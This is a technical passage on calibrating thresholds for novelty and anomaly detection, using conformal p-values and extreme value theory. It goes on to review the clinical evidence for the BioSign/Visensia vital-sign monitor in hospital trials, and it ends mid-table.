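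Hyndman and Frazier recommend more data than this minimum, with a rule of thumb that nα should be at least 10. That means 1,000 examples for a rate of 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. When there are fewer, they fit a standard curve for extreme values, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the highest scores and extrapolate. In the two-cluster machine, the share of normal readings above κ falls exponentially as κ rises, which is the simplest case of this curve. The top 10% of scores start at 4.83, and extending the curve gives a threshold of 9.44 for a rate of 0.1%. Extrapolating requires the assumption that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data, which the conformal argument doesn't require.

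A simulation study compared the two approaches on a one-dimensional problem much like the two-cluster machine. Each dataset had 990 values from two equal clusters and ten anomalies in the gap between them, and the target rate was 1%. With a fitted Gaussian mixture, counting found 87% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while extrapolating the tail found 96% with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A rule based on distance from the median found none. Counting did worse than extrapolation partly because it could flag only about ten values, and some of those were extreme members of the two clusters. This limit arose because the sample used to set the threshold included the anomalies, as it does when an analyst cleans up an existing dataset. A monitoring system calibrated on clean data does not have the same limit.

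Calibration can also correct the imbalance between operating modes. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies a density model to particle showers in a calorimeter, which measures particle energy. It divides the showers into five energy ranges and ranks each new shower only against calibration showers in the same range, so the limit on false alarms holds in every range. The two-cluster machine could likewise have a separate threshold for each mode if the operator knows which mode it is in. A 1% false-alarm rate would then require at least 99 calibration readings from each mode.

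### The rate that one deployed threshold delivers

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. But a hospital or factory sets its threshold from one calibration set and keeps it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, emphasise that the average guarantee may offer little reassurance to an individual user, whose calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance.

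A designer aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate sets κ to the highest score among 99 calibration readings. The true rate exceeds 2% if none of those readings falls in the most unusual 2% of normal data. The probability of that is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%.

More generally, if the scores are continuous and the readings independent, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For α = 1% this gives:

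| Calibration readings | Threshold κ | True false-alarm rate in 90% of cases | Chance that it exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | highest score | 0.05% to 3.0% | 13.5% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.54% to 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.84% to 1.2% | negligible |

If the threshold is set on n normal calibration inputs to give a target false-alarm rate α, the relative spread of the actual rate around that target shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). A target of 0.1% therefore requires about ten times as much calibration data as a target of 1% for the same relative precision.

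The error from an unlucky calibration set doesn't average out during operation, because every new input is compared with the same set. When the calibration scores are low by chance, the p-values of all new inputs tend to be too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two draws of a calibration set.

A designer who wants assurance about the false-alarm rate of the actual threshold, κ, has to set it higher. To be 95% confident that this rate is at most 1%, the designer must set κ to the fifth highest of 999 calibration scores instead of the tenth. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but the system also detects fewer novel inputs. This kind of assurance requires at least 299 calibration readings, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%.

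This calculation assumes that the designer fixes α in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so the designer can choose a threshold after looking at the calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration readings and 90% confidence, one version of their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

All of these numbers are counts of independent readings. Successive readings from a machine or patient resemble each other, so 1,000 readings from one afternoon may carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones. In French mortality records from 1816 to 1999, Hyndman and Frazier found that a score in the top 10% was followed by another the next year 25% of the time, compared with the 10% expected under independence. They note that the share of high scores is still a reasonable estimate in such data, but less precise than the number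 of observations suggests.

The problem is worse if the threshold is meant for a machine or patient that contributed no data. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) examines how much evidence is needed to certify a threshold for a new product category in visual inspection of manufactured goods. Without further assumptions, 95% confidence in a false-alarm limit of 20%, 10% or 5% requires at least 14, 29 or 59 independent categories, respectively, even if no calibration image causes a false alarm. Extra images of the same category do not count toward these totals. By the same reasoning, a million readings from three pumps count as only three examples.

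They also tested thresholds based on four normal images of the category itself, which make 1/5 the lowest possible p-value. When they added noise to the test images, the false-alarm rate on one benchmark reached 34%, against a target of 20%. On the other benchmark, the corresponding rates stayed below the target. Calibration gives little assurance about the false-alarm rate under conditions that differ from those in the calibration set.

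*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that unnoticed faults in the calibration set often push the false-alarm rate well below its target and reduce detection. For example, with 999 calibration readings and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth highest score. If five of the readings come from a fault and have the five highest scores, the threshold is only the fifth highest score among the normal readings, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5%. If 100 readings come from a fault and all score above the normal ones, the threshold is the tenth highest fault score, and the system will miss about 90% of similar faults in operation. The false-alarm rate can rise above its target if the faults score lower than normal readings, but this is unlikely with a reasonably accurate detector.

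### Why the fitting data cannot set the threshold

Setting the threshold from training scores instead of calibration scores makes it too tight. The model has adapted to the training examples, so they look more normal than new readings from the same process, and false alarms exceed the target.

If a designer fits a single Gaussian to 50 readings of ten measurements each, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of those readings is exactly 10, because the covariance matrix comes from the same readings. For new normal readings, the average is 13.4. A threshold that leaves about 5% of the training readings outside will flag about 24% of new normal ones. With 1,000 training readings, the two averages are 10 and 10.1, and the difference in flagging rates nearly disappears.

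Setting the threshold from training scores works much worse for flexible models. In a kernel density estimate with examples at 0, 1, 7 and 8 and a kernel width of 0.1, each example lies at the centre of its own kernel, so it scores about 0. A new reading at 0.5 scores 11.8. A threshold at the highest training score would flag almost anything that isn't a copy of a training example.

Keeping the calibration data separate prevents this, because the model treats calibration examples and new inputs alike, but it leaves less data for fitting. *Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Support Vector Machines* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues) gives the example of jet engines that send only a few measurements to the ground over a satellite or airport link. The monitoring system has to learn what is normal for an engine within a few flights, and every reading held back makes the model worse.

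A compromise is to divide the data into, say, ten parts and score each part with a model fitted to the other nine. Each example is then scored by a model that was not fitted to it, and all the examples help fit the models and set the threshold. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the guarantees for such methods differ from the exact guarantee for a single split, and some versions also rely on the model changing little when a few examples are left out.

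### Tuning on known faults, and the novelties that remain

If a few abnormal examples exist, the designer can choose κ to catch them. Worn bearings in the pump run at about 67 °C, with the same spread as normal ones. Catching 90% of their readings requires κ = 4.07, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. This is a sensible way to balance false alarms against missed worn bearings. But a different fault that heats the bearing to only 63 °C would trigger an alarm in 24% of readings, and the designer could not learn this from the tuning data.

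Tuning the threshold on labelled faults requires the data that a model of normal data was supposed to make unnecessary. The few labelled faults that exist are rarely representative. Clifton and colleagues note that abnormal examples from one system may not apply to another. A heart rate of 50 beats per minute may be a serious sign in one patient and ordinary in a healthier patient of the same age. Small samples also make the detection rate uncertain. If a threshold catches nine of ten independent examples of a fault, the true detection rate for that fault could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Even this range is too optimistic if the designer chose the threshold to catch those same ten examples.

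Clifton and colleagues generate artificial faults instead. They scatter points evenly in and around the normal data and label as abnormal those that are clearly further from any normal example than normal examples typically are from their neighbours. They use these points, together with artificial normal ones, to convert novelty scores into probabilities of abnormality, and set the threshold on the probability. The method needs no real faults, but its probabilities are only as accurate as the assumption that real faults are spread like the artificial ones, a weakness it shares with Bishop's uniform density.

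None of these methods controls the share of novel inputs that the system misses. Tuning comes closest, but it adjusts the detection rate only for faults like the known ones.

Bates and colleagues applied the same detector to seven benchmark datasets, adjusting the cut-off to each batch of inputs to guarantee that, on average, at most 20% of the flagged inputs would be normal. The detector found an average of 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle dataset, 68% in credit card transactions, 18% in mammography data and none in a dataset called ALOI. On all seven datasets, the average share of flagged inputs that were normal was below 20% or within a fraction of a percentage point of it.

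More calibration data would make the false-alarm rate more predictable, but the detector would still miss some novel inputs. For example, readings from a temperature sensor stuck at exactly 60 °C have a p-value of 1 however large the calibration set is, so the detector would not flag them.

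## How many false alarms will a fixed threshold raise over time?

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to each reading, so false alarms add up when a system takes many readings. A bedside monitor that records a patient's vital signs every 20 seconds takes 4,320 readings a day. At a rate of 1%, it flags about 43 of them on a day when nothing is wrong. A ward with 20 such patients would have one false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

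If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m normal readings is

1 − (1 − α)^m

where α is the false-alarm rate for one reading. With α = 1%, this chance reaches one half after 69 readings, or 23 minutes. To limit the monitor to an average of one false alarm per patient per day, the designer needs α = 0.023%. For a 99% chance of getting through a whole day without any, α has to be about one in 430,000.

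The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare novel inputs are. Suppose one reading in a thousand is novel, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 1%. Out of 100,000 readings, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal readings. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of normal and novel readings, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

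Better detection hardly helps in this example. Even if the system caught every novel reading, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47% if the detection rate stayed at 90%.

### Correlated readings

Correlation between successive readings leaves the average number of false alarms at mα but changes how they are spread over time. Vital signs usually change little in 20 seconds, so an unusual reading tends to be followed by more of them. If flagged readings come in runs of ten on average, the 43 in a day form about four episodes of a little over three minutes each, and a nurse who responds once per episode is interrupted about four times instead of 43.

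With a stricter threshold, correlation mainly affects how many days have no false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags one normal reading a day on average. If the readings are independent, about 63% of days have at least one false alarm. If the flags come in runs of ten, only about 10% of days do. The extremal index is the reciprocal of the average run length. Here it is 0.1, so the highest of m correlated scores has roughly the same distribution as the highest of m/10 independent ones.

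A designer can also use correlation to remove false alarms. Hyndman and Frazier applied a 1% threshold to 29,240 novelty scores from French mortality rates, which would flag about 292 even if nothing unusual had happened. They kept a flagged value only if the threshold flagged at least three age groups of the same sex in the same year, because a war or an epidemic affects many ages at once, while chance alarms should be scattered. The 309 remaining values coincided with events such as the cholera outbreaks of 1832 and 1849 and the two world wars. Monitoring systems can apply a similar rule over time and sound an alarm only if the abnormality persists.

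### The highest score among many normal readings

Designers can use extreme value theory to set κ for a longer period, based on how high the highest score among m normal readings is likely to be. If κ is the 99th percentile of the highest score among one day's 4,320 normal readings, about one day in a hundred will have at least one false alarm.

For independent readings, this is equivalent to choosing a very small α, so the designer could in principle set κ by counting calibration scores. But by Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb, nα should be at least 10, so a rate of one in 430,000 requires 4.3 million calibration readings, which would take almost three years to collect from one patient. Extreme value theory replaces most of this data with an assumption about the shape of the tail.

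The two-cluster machine needs no approximation for the tail, because the share of its normal readings that score above a high κ is 4πe^(−κ). The chance that all m scores stay below κ is therefore

(1 − 4πe^(−κ))^m ≈ exp(−4πm e^(−κ))

With 4,320 readings a day, a 99% chance of a day without false alarms requires κ = 15.5, compared with 7.14 for a 1% false-alarm rate per reading. Each tenfold increase in the number of readings raises the required κ by 2.3.

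The higher threshold makes the system miss more novel inputs. The point (4, 0), halfway between the clusters, scores 9.84. Normal readings score at least that high about three times a day, so a system limited to one false alarm a day on average (κ = 10.9) already accepts this point. At κ = 15.5, the system flags only inputs that are at least about five standard deviations from both cluster centres. The centres are eight standard deviations apart, so no point on the line between them can trigger an alarm. We can use extreme value theory to find the threshold for a given tolerance of false alarms, but this doesn't make the model better at separating novel inputs from normal ones.

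### The three limit families

The theory rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) restates for use in anomaly detection. Take the highest of m independent values from one distribution, and shift and rescale it in a way that may depend on m. If the result settles down to a fixed distribution as m grows, without shrinking to a single value, that distribution must have the form

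H(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ)), where 1 + ξy > 0

Here y is the highest value after subtracting a location parameter and dividing by a scale parameter. The shape parameter ξ depends on how quickly the tail of the original distribution thins out. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−y)). In the standard sign convention, the three families are:

| Family | Shape ξ | Tail of the original distribution | Example |
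|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | zero | thins out faster than any power | exponential, Gaussian |
| Fréchet | positive | thins out like a power, so very high values are more common | Student's t |
| Weibull | negative | stops at a finite maximum | uniform |

The highest score from the two-cluster machine follows a Gumbel distribution with location log(4πm) and scale 1.

Real samples can be far from the theoretical limit. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that Gaussian data approach their Gumbel limit, where the shape parameter is zero, so slowly that the parameter is negative in practice. A designer who fits the tail of Gaussian measurements should therefore expect a value below zero.

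One way to apply the theorem is to split the calibration data into blocks such as days, take the highest score from each block and fit H to these maxima. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, describes this as one of several ways to set a threshold. Daily maxima already reflect the correlation between readings on the same day. But the method uses only one of each day's 4,320 scores, so it needs many days of data.

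### Fitting the tail above a cut-off

The peaks-over-threshold method uses more of the data. The designer picks a cut-off u, above which the tail is assumed to begin, and fits a curve to all the scores above it. The cut-off is usually lower than the alarm threshold κ. For a wide range of distributions, the scores above a high cut-off approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(z > u + t, given z > u) ≈ (1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

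The shape ξ is the same as in H, and σ is a scale that depends on the cut-off. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−t/σ). If a share q of normal scores lies above u, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of α is

κ = u + (σ/ξ) [(q/α)^ξ − 1], or κ = u + σ log(q/α) when ξ = 0

In the two-cluster machine, the top 10% of scores start at 4.83, and ξ = 0 and σ = 1. For α = 1/430,000, the formula gives κ = 15.5, the same as the exact calculation.

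The designer has to estimate ξ, and small errors have a large effect this far into the tail. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the cut-off. With 1,000 calibration readings from the two-cluster machine, k is 100 and the standard error is 0.1. If the estimate is too low by that amount and σ is correct, κ is 11.4 and a false alarm occurs on 46% of days instead of 1%. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, κ is 23.9, and the system doesn't flag an input near the larger cluster until it is 6.6 standard deviations from that cluster's centre. For a less extreme target of 0.1% per reading, the same errors would only move κ from 9.4 to 8.5 or 10.7.

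Recent detectors mostly use the method for these less extreme targets. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) describes a monitor for data streams whose tail fit could in principle give false-alarm rates below one in N, where N is the number of normal scores, but the paper tests it only at rates of 1% and 0.1%. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 of them, and describes its 1% false-positive rate as a target rather than a guarantee.

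### Where should the tail begin?

Raising the cut-off reduces bias but increases variance. The Pareto curve may not apply to scores from the body of the distribution, and a higher cut-off excludes more of them. It also leaves fewer scores to fit, so the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose the cut-off and found none entirely satisfactory. The body of a distribution usually changes gradually into its tail, so there is no correct cut-off. In their simulations, they estimated the level that only one value in a thousand exceeds. The cut-off that would have given the most accurate estimate for each sample usually left between 10% and 13% of the data in the tail. For reliable fitting, they suggest at least about 20 values above the cut-off. That number should grow with the sample, but more slowly than the sample does.

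They also applied the methods to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padua to estimate the 100-year level. Methods that fitted the generalised Pareto distribution placed between 34 and 663 totals in the tail, but their estimates ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. Methods that mostly relied on a power-law tail gave estimates of 48 to 348 mm. In this dataset, the assumed form of the tail mattered more than the cut-off for the tail.

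A designer can repeat the fit to the novelty scores with several cut-offs and see whether κ changes. When Hyndman and Frazier did this with the mortality data, they found the same unusual years with every cut-off that put between 3% and 10% of the scores in the tail.

### Distance to the nearest component

These methods apply to a single number, but most monitoring systems record several measurements at once. *Novelty detection using extreme value statistics* (Roberts, 1999) proposed extreme value theory as a more principled alternative to heuristic thresholds, with medical applications that included epileptic seizures and hand tremor. For a Gaussian mixture, Roberts measured the distance from the input to the nearest component. The Gumbel distribution then gives the probability that the greatest such distance among m normal readings would be smaller. If this probability is very high, the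 input is probably novel. *Extreme value-based novelty detection* (Steyn, 2017) calls this the Winner-Takes-All method.

Clifton, Hugueny and Tarassenko argued in *Novelty detection with multivariate extreme value statistics* (2011) that existing methods of this kind were appropriate only for a single measurement whose density has a single peak. If the density has several peaks, its value at an input depends on all the components, not just the nearest. Suppose a mixture has 400 components with equal weights and spreads. One input is four standard deviations from one component, another is four standard deviations from 50, and both are far from all the other components. Both inputs are equally far from their nearest component, but the density at the second is 50 times higher, which lowers its novelty score by 3.9.

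Even with one component, the threshold distance must increase with the number of measurements per reading to keep the same false alarm rate. An average of one false alarm in 4,320 readings requires a distance of 3.68 for one Gaussian measurement and 4.66 for four.

### From the measurements to their densities

The Oxford researchers' remedy is to stop looking for extremes among the measurements and to look for them among the density values. However many measurements x contains, y = p(x) is one number. The method works as follows:

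1. Fit the density model p(x) to normal data.
2. Compute the density y for each of a large number of normal inputs, which can be real readings or samples from the model.
3. Find the distribution G(y), the probability that a normal input has a density of y or less.
4. Choose a low density u as the cut-off, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which densities fall short of u.
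5. Use the fitted tail to find the density that normal inputs will fall below as rarely as the designer wants.

An input counts as extreme if the model gives it a low density, even when no single measurement is extreme. For example, a slight rise in a patient's breathing rate combined with a slight fall in blood oxygen is improbable and typically indicates failing respiratory function.

For a single Gaussian, G has an exact formula. With two measurements, G(y) is f, the ratio of y to the peak density, so 1% of normal inputs have a density below 1% of the peak. With four measurements, G(y) is f(1 − log f), so 5.6% have a density below 1% of the peak. The Mahalanobis calculation gives the same results, but steps 2 to 5 also work for mixtures where G has no formula.

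A density can't be negative, so a shortfall below u can't exceed u. The fitted ξ must therefore be negative, with σ = −ξu. In the two-cluster machine, G(y) = 4πy for low densities, so densities below the cut-off are spread evenly between 0 and u, which gives ξ = −1 and σ = u. Steyn shows that, for a Gaussian, the lowest density values also belong to the Weibull family. This is consistent with the Gumbel distribution of the highest novelty scores, because taking the logarithm changes the shape of the tail. Both calculations put the threshold for the two-cluster machine at κ = 15.5.

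### A test on hospital data

Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2013), in *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces*, applied the method to a model from a hospital monitoring system. The model has 400 Gaussian kernels and covers four measurements: heart rate, breathing rate, blood-oxygen saturation and systolic blood pressure. The researchers drew 100,000 samples from the model and computed their densities. About 1.5% of the samples were beyond the threshold in clinical use. If normal patients followed the model exactly, one reading every 20 seconds would produce about 65 flagged readings per patient per day.

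The researchers used the clinical threshold as the cut-off u and checked the tail in several ways. The estimated shape was stable over a wide range of cut-offs and became erratic only below a density of 0.00003, where little data remained. The scale grew in proportion to the cut-off, as it should if σ = −ξu. The average shortfall changed linearly with the cut-off, as it does for a generalised Pareto distribution. The fitted curve matched readings from stable patients over most of the tail, but not at the far end.

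That last discrepancy matters for long-term monitoring because a designer would look at the far end for a threshold that normal patients rarely cross. The paper also swaps the signs of ξ for the Fréchet and Weibull families, and gives the peak density of a standard Gaussian with n measurements as (2π)^(−1/n) instead of (2π)^(−n/2). Its numerical peaks, 0.0635 for three measurements and 0.0016 for seven, are correct. More seriously, its estimates of ξ are close to zero for most cut-offs. If σ = −ξu, the scale σ would then also be close to zero, and nearly all the densities in the tail would have to be just below the cut-off.

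Clifton and colleagues also checked whether the readings behaved like independent samples from one distribution by counting records, meaning readings with a lower density than any before them. Among N independent readings, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or about log N + 0.58. By the time the stable patients' data had produced 20 records, the same number of independent readings would have produced about 12, with a standard deviation of about 3. Samples drawn from the model produced records at close to the expected rate.

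The researchers concluded that their method is robust to dependence because the tail still fitted well. This is reasonable for the share of readings beyond a given density, which can still be estimated from correlated data. But the number of separate alarms depends on how the extreme readings cluster. Belzile and Davison found that correlation between successive values causes large biases in estimates of the highest level reached over a long period unless the analyst accounts for it.

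### When the model has the wrong tail

In the hospital study, Clifton and colleagues drew a million samples from the model and found that the densities in the samples' tail were distributed very differently from those of real stable patients. The model had been fitted mainly to the bulk of the data, and it was a poor guide to how often normal patients have extreme readings. A tail fitted to the model's samples would have been wrong in the same way, however many they drew. They therefore recommend fitting the tail to real normal readings.

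The error can be very large at the low false-alarm rates that continuous monitoring requires. If a Gaussian is again fitted to data from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a threshold meant to give a false alarm on one day in a hundred, at 4,320 readings a day, would be 4.72 standard deviations from the mean. It would actually raise about 11 false alarms a day.

Fitting the tail to the real scores would reveal the problem, because ξ would be 0.5 instead of zero. But Belzile and Davison found that the standard estimates become less accurate when ξ is that large. Hyndman and Frazier suggest choosing a density with heavier tails when in doubt. In their simulations with skewed data and a 1% target, scores from a t distribution gave nearly the same false-alarm rate as scores from the correct density, while scores from a Gaussian did noticeably worse even with large samples.

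In the hospital data, readings beyond the clinical threshold also had a different distribution in deteriorating patients than in stable ones. Clifton and colleagues suggest using this difference to separate real alarms from false ones, although comparing the distributions doesn't show how many false alarms such a rule would prevent. *One-class classification of point patterns of extremes* develops a related idea for accelerometer recordings of epileptic seizures. It aims to reduce false alarms by combining several kinds of information from all the extreme readings in a set.

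## Has the method helped in hospital monitoring?

BioSign, later renamed Visensia, is the hospital monitor with 400 Gaussian kernels whose extreme scores the Oxford researchers analysed. Lionel Tarassenko's group at the University of Oxford developed it some years after the 1994 test on epileptic seizures, and OBS Medical sells it. Hospitals in Europe, North America and Japan have studied it since 2003. It recognises abnormal vital signs well, but there is little evidence that patients do better when nurses receive its alerts.

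### The scores that nurses already use

Most hospitals watch for deterioration with an early warning score. Every few hours, a nurse measures a patient's vital signs, looks up the points for each one in a table and adds them up. A high total calls for more frequent checks or a doctor. *A Large-Scale Clinical Validation of an Integrated Monitoring System* (Clifton, Wong and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the table that Oxford's hospitals adopted. For example, a heart rate between 54 and 104 beats per minute scores 0, and a rate of 128 or more scores 3.

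Nurses sometimes add up the scores incorrectly, and patients can deteriorate between measurements. The table also scores each vital sign separately. A patient with a heart rate of 104, 25 breaths per minute, an oxygen saturation of 94% and a systolic blood pressure of 102 mmHg scores 0, although all four values are at the edge of the range that scores 0. A density model of all the vital signs together can give this combination a high novelty score.

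Ordinary bedside monitors measure vital signs continuously, but they compare each one only with its own limits. Clifton and colleagues cite research in which up to 86% of the monitors' alarms were false.

### From recordings to an alarm

BioSign's model comes from over 3,000 hours of recordings from acutely ill patients, or about 2.3 million sets of vital signs. The developers built the alarm as follows:

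1. Standardise each vital sign by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the choice of units doesn't matter.
2. Summarise the data with 500 centres, using the k-means algorithm, which moves the centres until each one is the mean of the readings closest to it.
3. Discard the 100 most outlying centres, because some of the recorded patients were deteriorating.
4. Put an equally weighted Gaussian kernel on each remaining centre, and use the resulting density to compute novelty scores.
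5. Choose a fixed threshold κ by cross-validation on separate recordings.
6. Raise an alarm only if the score is above κ for four minutes in any five.

The normal data here describe what is usual for a hospital patient rather than a healthy person, and this choice affects which readings count as unusual. Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues (2013) built a similar model in *Modelling physiological deterioration in post-operative patient vital-sign data*, using readings from surgical patients on the day they went home. Among patients who recovered normally, average systolic pressure was 116 mmHg when they arrived on the ward and 132 mmHg when they left, so the early readings of a patient who is recovering as expected can be unusual under this model.

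Summarising the data with k-means distorts the density. The algorithm places centres so that readings are close to their nearest centre, which gives sparse regions a larger share of the centres than of the readings. Suppose 98% of the readings form one cluster, 2% form another, and k-means puts one centre in each. With equal weights, the model's density estimate for the rare cluster is 25 times too high, which lowers its novelty score by 3.2. Removing the outlying centres partly offsets this. Clifton and colleagues also tried weighting each kernel by the number of readings closest to its centre.

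The four-minute rule helps prevent false alarms from brief disturbances, such as a patient moving or a sensor losing contact. With a reading every 20 seconds, 12 of the 15 readings in a five-minute window have to be above κ. Even if random noise pushed one reading in five above the threshold, only about one window in a million would trigger an alarm. The rule doesn't prevent false alarms when a sensor slips and stays out of place, or when a stable patient's vital signs are unusual for hours. It also delays every alarm by at least four minutes, which hardly matters if a patient deteriorates over several hours but does matter in a cardiac arrest.

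Nurses see an index from 0 to 5 instead of the novelty score, and an index above 3.0 triggers an alert. *Early detection of physiological deterioration in post-surgical patients using wearable technology* (Watkinson, Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) explains that if a vital sign is missing for over an hour, the software substitutes the model's mean value. This keeps the index running but treats an unknown value as an ordinary one. If the breathing sensor has come off, the index can't reflect a change in breathing.

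### The Oxford ward trial

The first large trial took place at Oxford's John Radcliffe Hospital between 2003 and 2005. According to a summary by NICE, which evaluates treatments and devices for the UK's National Health Service, Watkinson and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 high-risk medical and surgical patients to continuous monitoring for up to 72 hours or to ordinary ward care. Within 96 hours, 56% of the monitored patients and 58% of the others had a major event, meaning an urgent call to staff, a move to a higher level of care, a cardiac arrest or death. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.63 to 1.40, so the trial could not rule out a considerable benefit or a considerable harm.

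This result is weak evidence about the density model, because nurses never received its index. BioSign only recorded data in the monitored group, and the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry lists the assessment of BioSign as a separate study within that group. Many patients also spent much of the time unmonitored. Only 16% kept the equipment on for the full 72 hours, according to *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards* (van Loon, van Zaane and colleagues, 2015). The equipment was most often removed because nurses wanted the patient to move around or because the patient asked.

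The researchers checked afterwards whether abnormal episodes in the BioSign recordings predicted major events. Sensitivity, the share of patients with a major event who had such an episode, was 63%. Specificity, the share of the other patients who had none, was 52%, so BioSign would have raised an alert for the other 48%. If 56% of the recorded patients had a major event, an alert would raise a patient's probability of one only from 56% to 63%, and the absence of an alert would lower it only to 48%.

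### Why "true" alerts do not show a benefit

In BioSign's most favourable result, from the same trial, two senior clinicians reviewed 690 changes from a normal to an abnormal state and judged 652 of them, almost 95%, to be true episodes, meaning that the patient's vital signs really were abnormal. This is an achievement when most alarms from ordinary monitors are false, but it doesn't show that the alerts would have helped anyone.

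A fast heart rate can be real and still settle without treatment, or the staff may already know about it. An alert helps only if it gives staff new information early enough and they have an effective way to respond. The clinicians reviewed only the episodes that BioSign had picked out, so the 95% doesn't account for the patients it missed. Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration*, describe the valid episodes as ones that required a change in clinical management. Even if that is right, we can't tell from the trial whether acting on the alerts would have prevented major events, because nobody acted on them.

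A newer density model was also better at detecting abnormal vital signs than at predicting harm. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) reviews a kernel density model that compares patients' vital signs with those from the last 24 hours before an uneventful discharge. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.99 for detecting periods with a high early warning score, but only 0.59 to 0.61 for the hours before a serious adverse event. High scores are easier to detect because they depend largely on the same vital signs. The low AUROC for adverse events suggests that many are hard to detect from vital signs beforehand, at least with this model.

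Long warning times can be misleading too. NICE summarises a study of 14 cardiac arrests in which the first Visensia alert came an average of 15.1 hours before the arrest, while nurses first noted instability 9.3 hours before. The researchers looked back over 20 hours and had no comparison group. Van Loon and colleagues calculated that BioSign produced 2.93 alerts per patient per day in the Oxford trial. If alerts came at random at that rate, the first one in a 20-hour window would come about 13.7 hours before the end on average.

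A later study of 61 cardiac arrests and 729 control patients is more informative. The index was similar in both groups 24 hours before the arrest, but from 10 hours before, it was significantly higher in the patients who had an arrest. The averages of the individual vital signs showed no such trend. This suggests that combining the vital signs can reveal something that separate limits miss. However, the study was published only as an abstract, and NICE considers it to have too little detail to judge the quality of the evidence.

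### When nurses responded to the index

Nurses did act on the index in Pittsburgh, where Hravnak and colleagues studied a 24-bed trauma unit in 2006 and 2007. For the first eight weeks, the software recorded the index without displaying it. Over the next 16 weeks, the staff could see it and learned to use it. In the final eight weeks, nurses followed a set procedure whenever the index reached 3.2.

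The researchers compared 326 patients from the first phase with 306 from the last. They defined instability by fixed limits on single vital signs, such as a heart rate above 140 or an oxygen saturation below 85%. The average time outside these limits fell from 57 to 25 minutes per admission, and the number of serious, persistent episodes fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Both differences were statistically significant. The share of patients with at least one serious episode also fell, from 20% to 15%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

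The system's developers said in an announcement carried by DAIC (2008), a cardiology trade magazine, that the index "enables significant improvement in clinical outcome" and is more reliable and timely than manual scoring. But NICE's *Evidence review* gives another possible explanation for the Pittsburgh results: ward care changed during the middle phase, including extra training for nurses and physicians. Better-trained staff might have responded sooner to unstable patients even without the index. The two groups were also in hospital at different times and were not randomized.

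Less time outside the limits also doesn't necessarily mean better health. Unexpected deaths fell from six to none, but total deaths fell only from seven to three, because deaths that staff expected rose from one to three. With so few deaths, the result depends heavily on how the researchers classified each one.

A second before-and-after study, by Watkinson and colleagues, followed patients in Oxford after major surgery on the stomach, liver or nearby organs. In the first phase, from 2009 to 2011, the system monitored 200 patients without showing staff the index. In the second, from 2011 to 2013, staff could see the index for 207 patients. The researchers had hoped to shorten the average stay by two days, but the median stay was 8.9 days in the first phase and 9.0 in the second.

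In the 36 hours before a death, cardiac arrest or unplanned admission to intensive care, the median time between nurses' checks fell from 1.5 hours in the first phase to 1 hour in the second. It did not change significantly for patients without such an event, which suggests that the extra checks went to the patients who needed them. Six patients died in hospital in the first phase and one in the second, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Unplanned admissions to intensive care rose from 20 to 26.

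Again, other things changed along with the index. The hospital replaced its paper early warning score between the phases, although the new score did not call for action significantly more often. Research staff also worked harder to keep patients connected, and the share of time with monitoring rose from 30% to 58%. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the density model from that of more monitoring.

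### The emergency-department comparison

Clifton and colleagues' 2013 study compared several alarm methods on recordings from the same 476 patients in the John Radcliffe's emergency department. Two emergency specialists read the patients' notes, without seeing the continuous recordings, and identified the occasions when staff had stepped up care for a reason that should show in the vital signs. This gave 29 deteriorating patients. Another 217 counted as normal because staff had not stepped up their care for any reason.

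The researchers counted each patient only once so that a few very ill patients with long stays and thousands of correlated readings would not dominate the results. A deteriorating patient counted as detected if the method raised an alarm within a set period before staff stepped up care, and the researchers varied this period up to an hour. A normal patient with one or more alarms counted as one false alarm.

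| Method | Normal patients flagged | Share of 217 |
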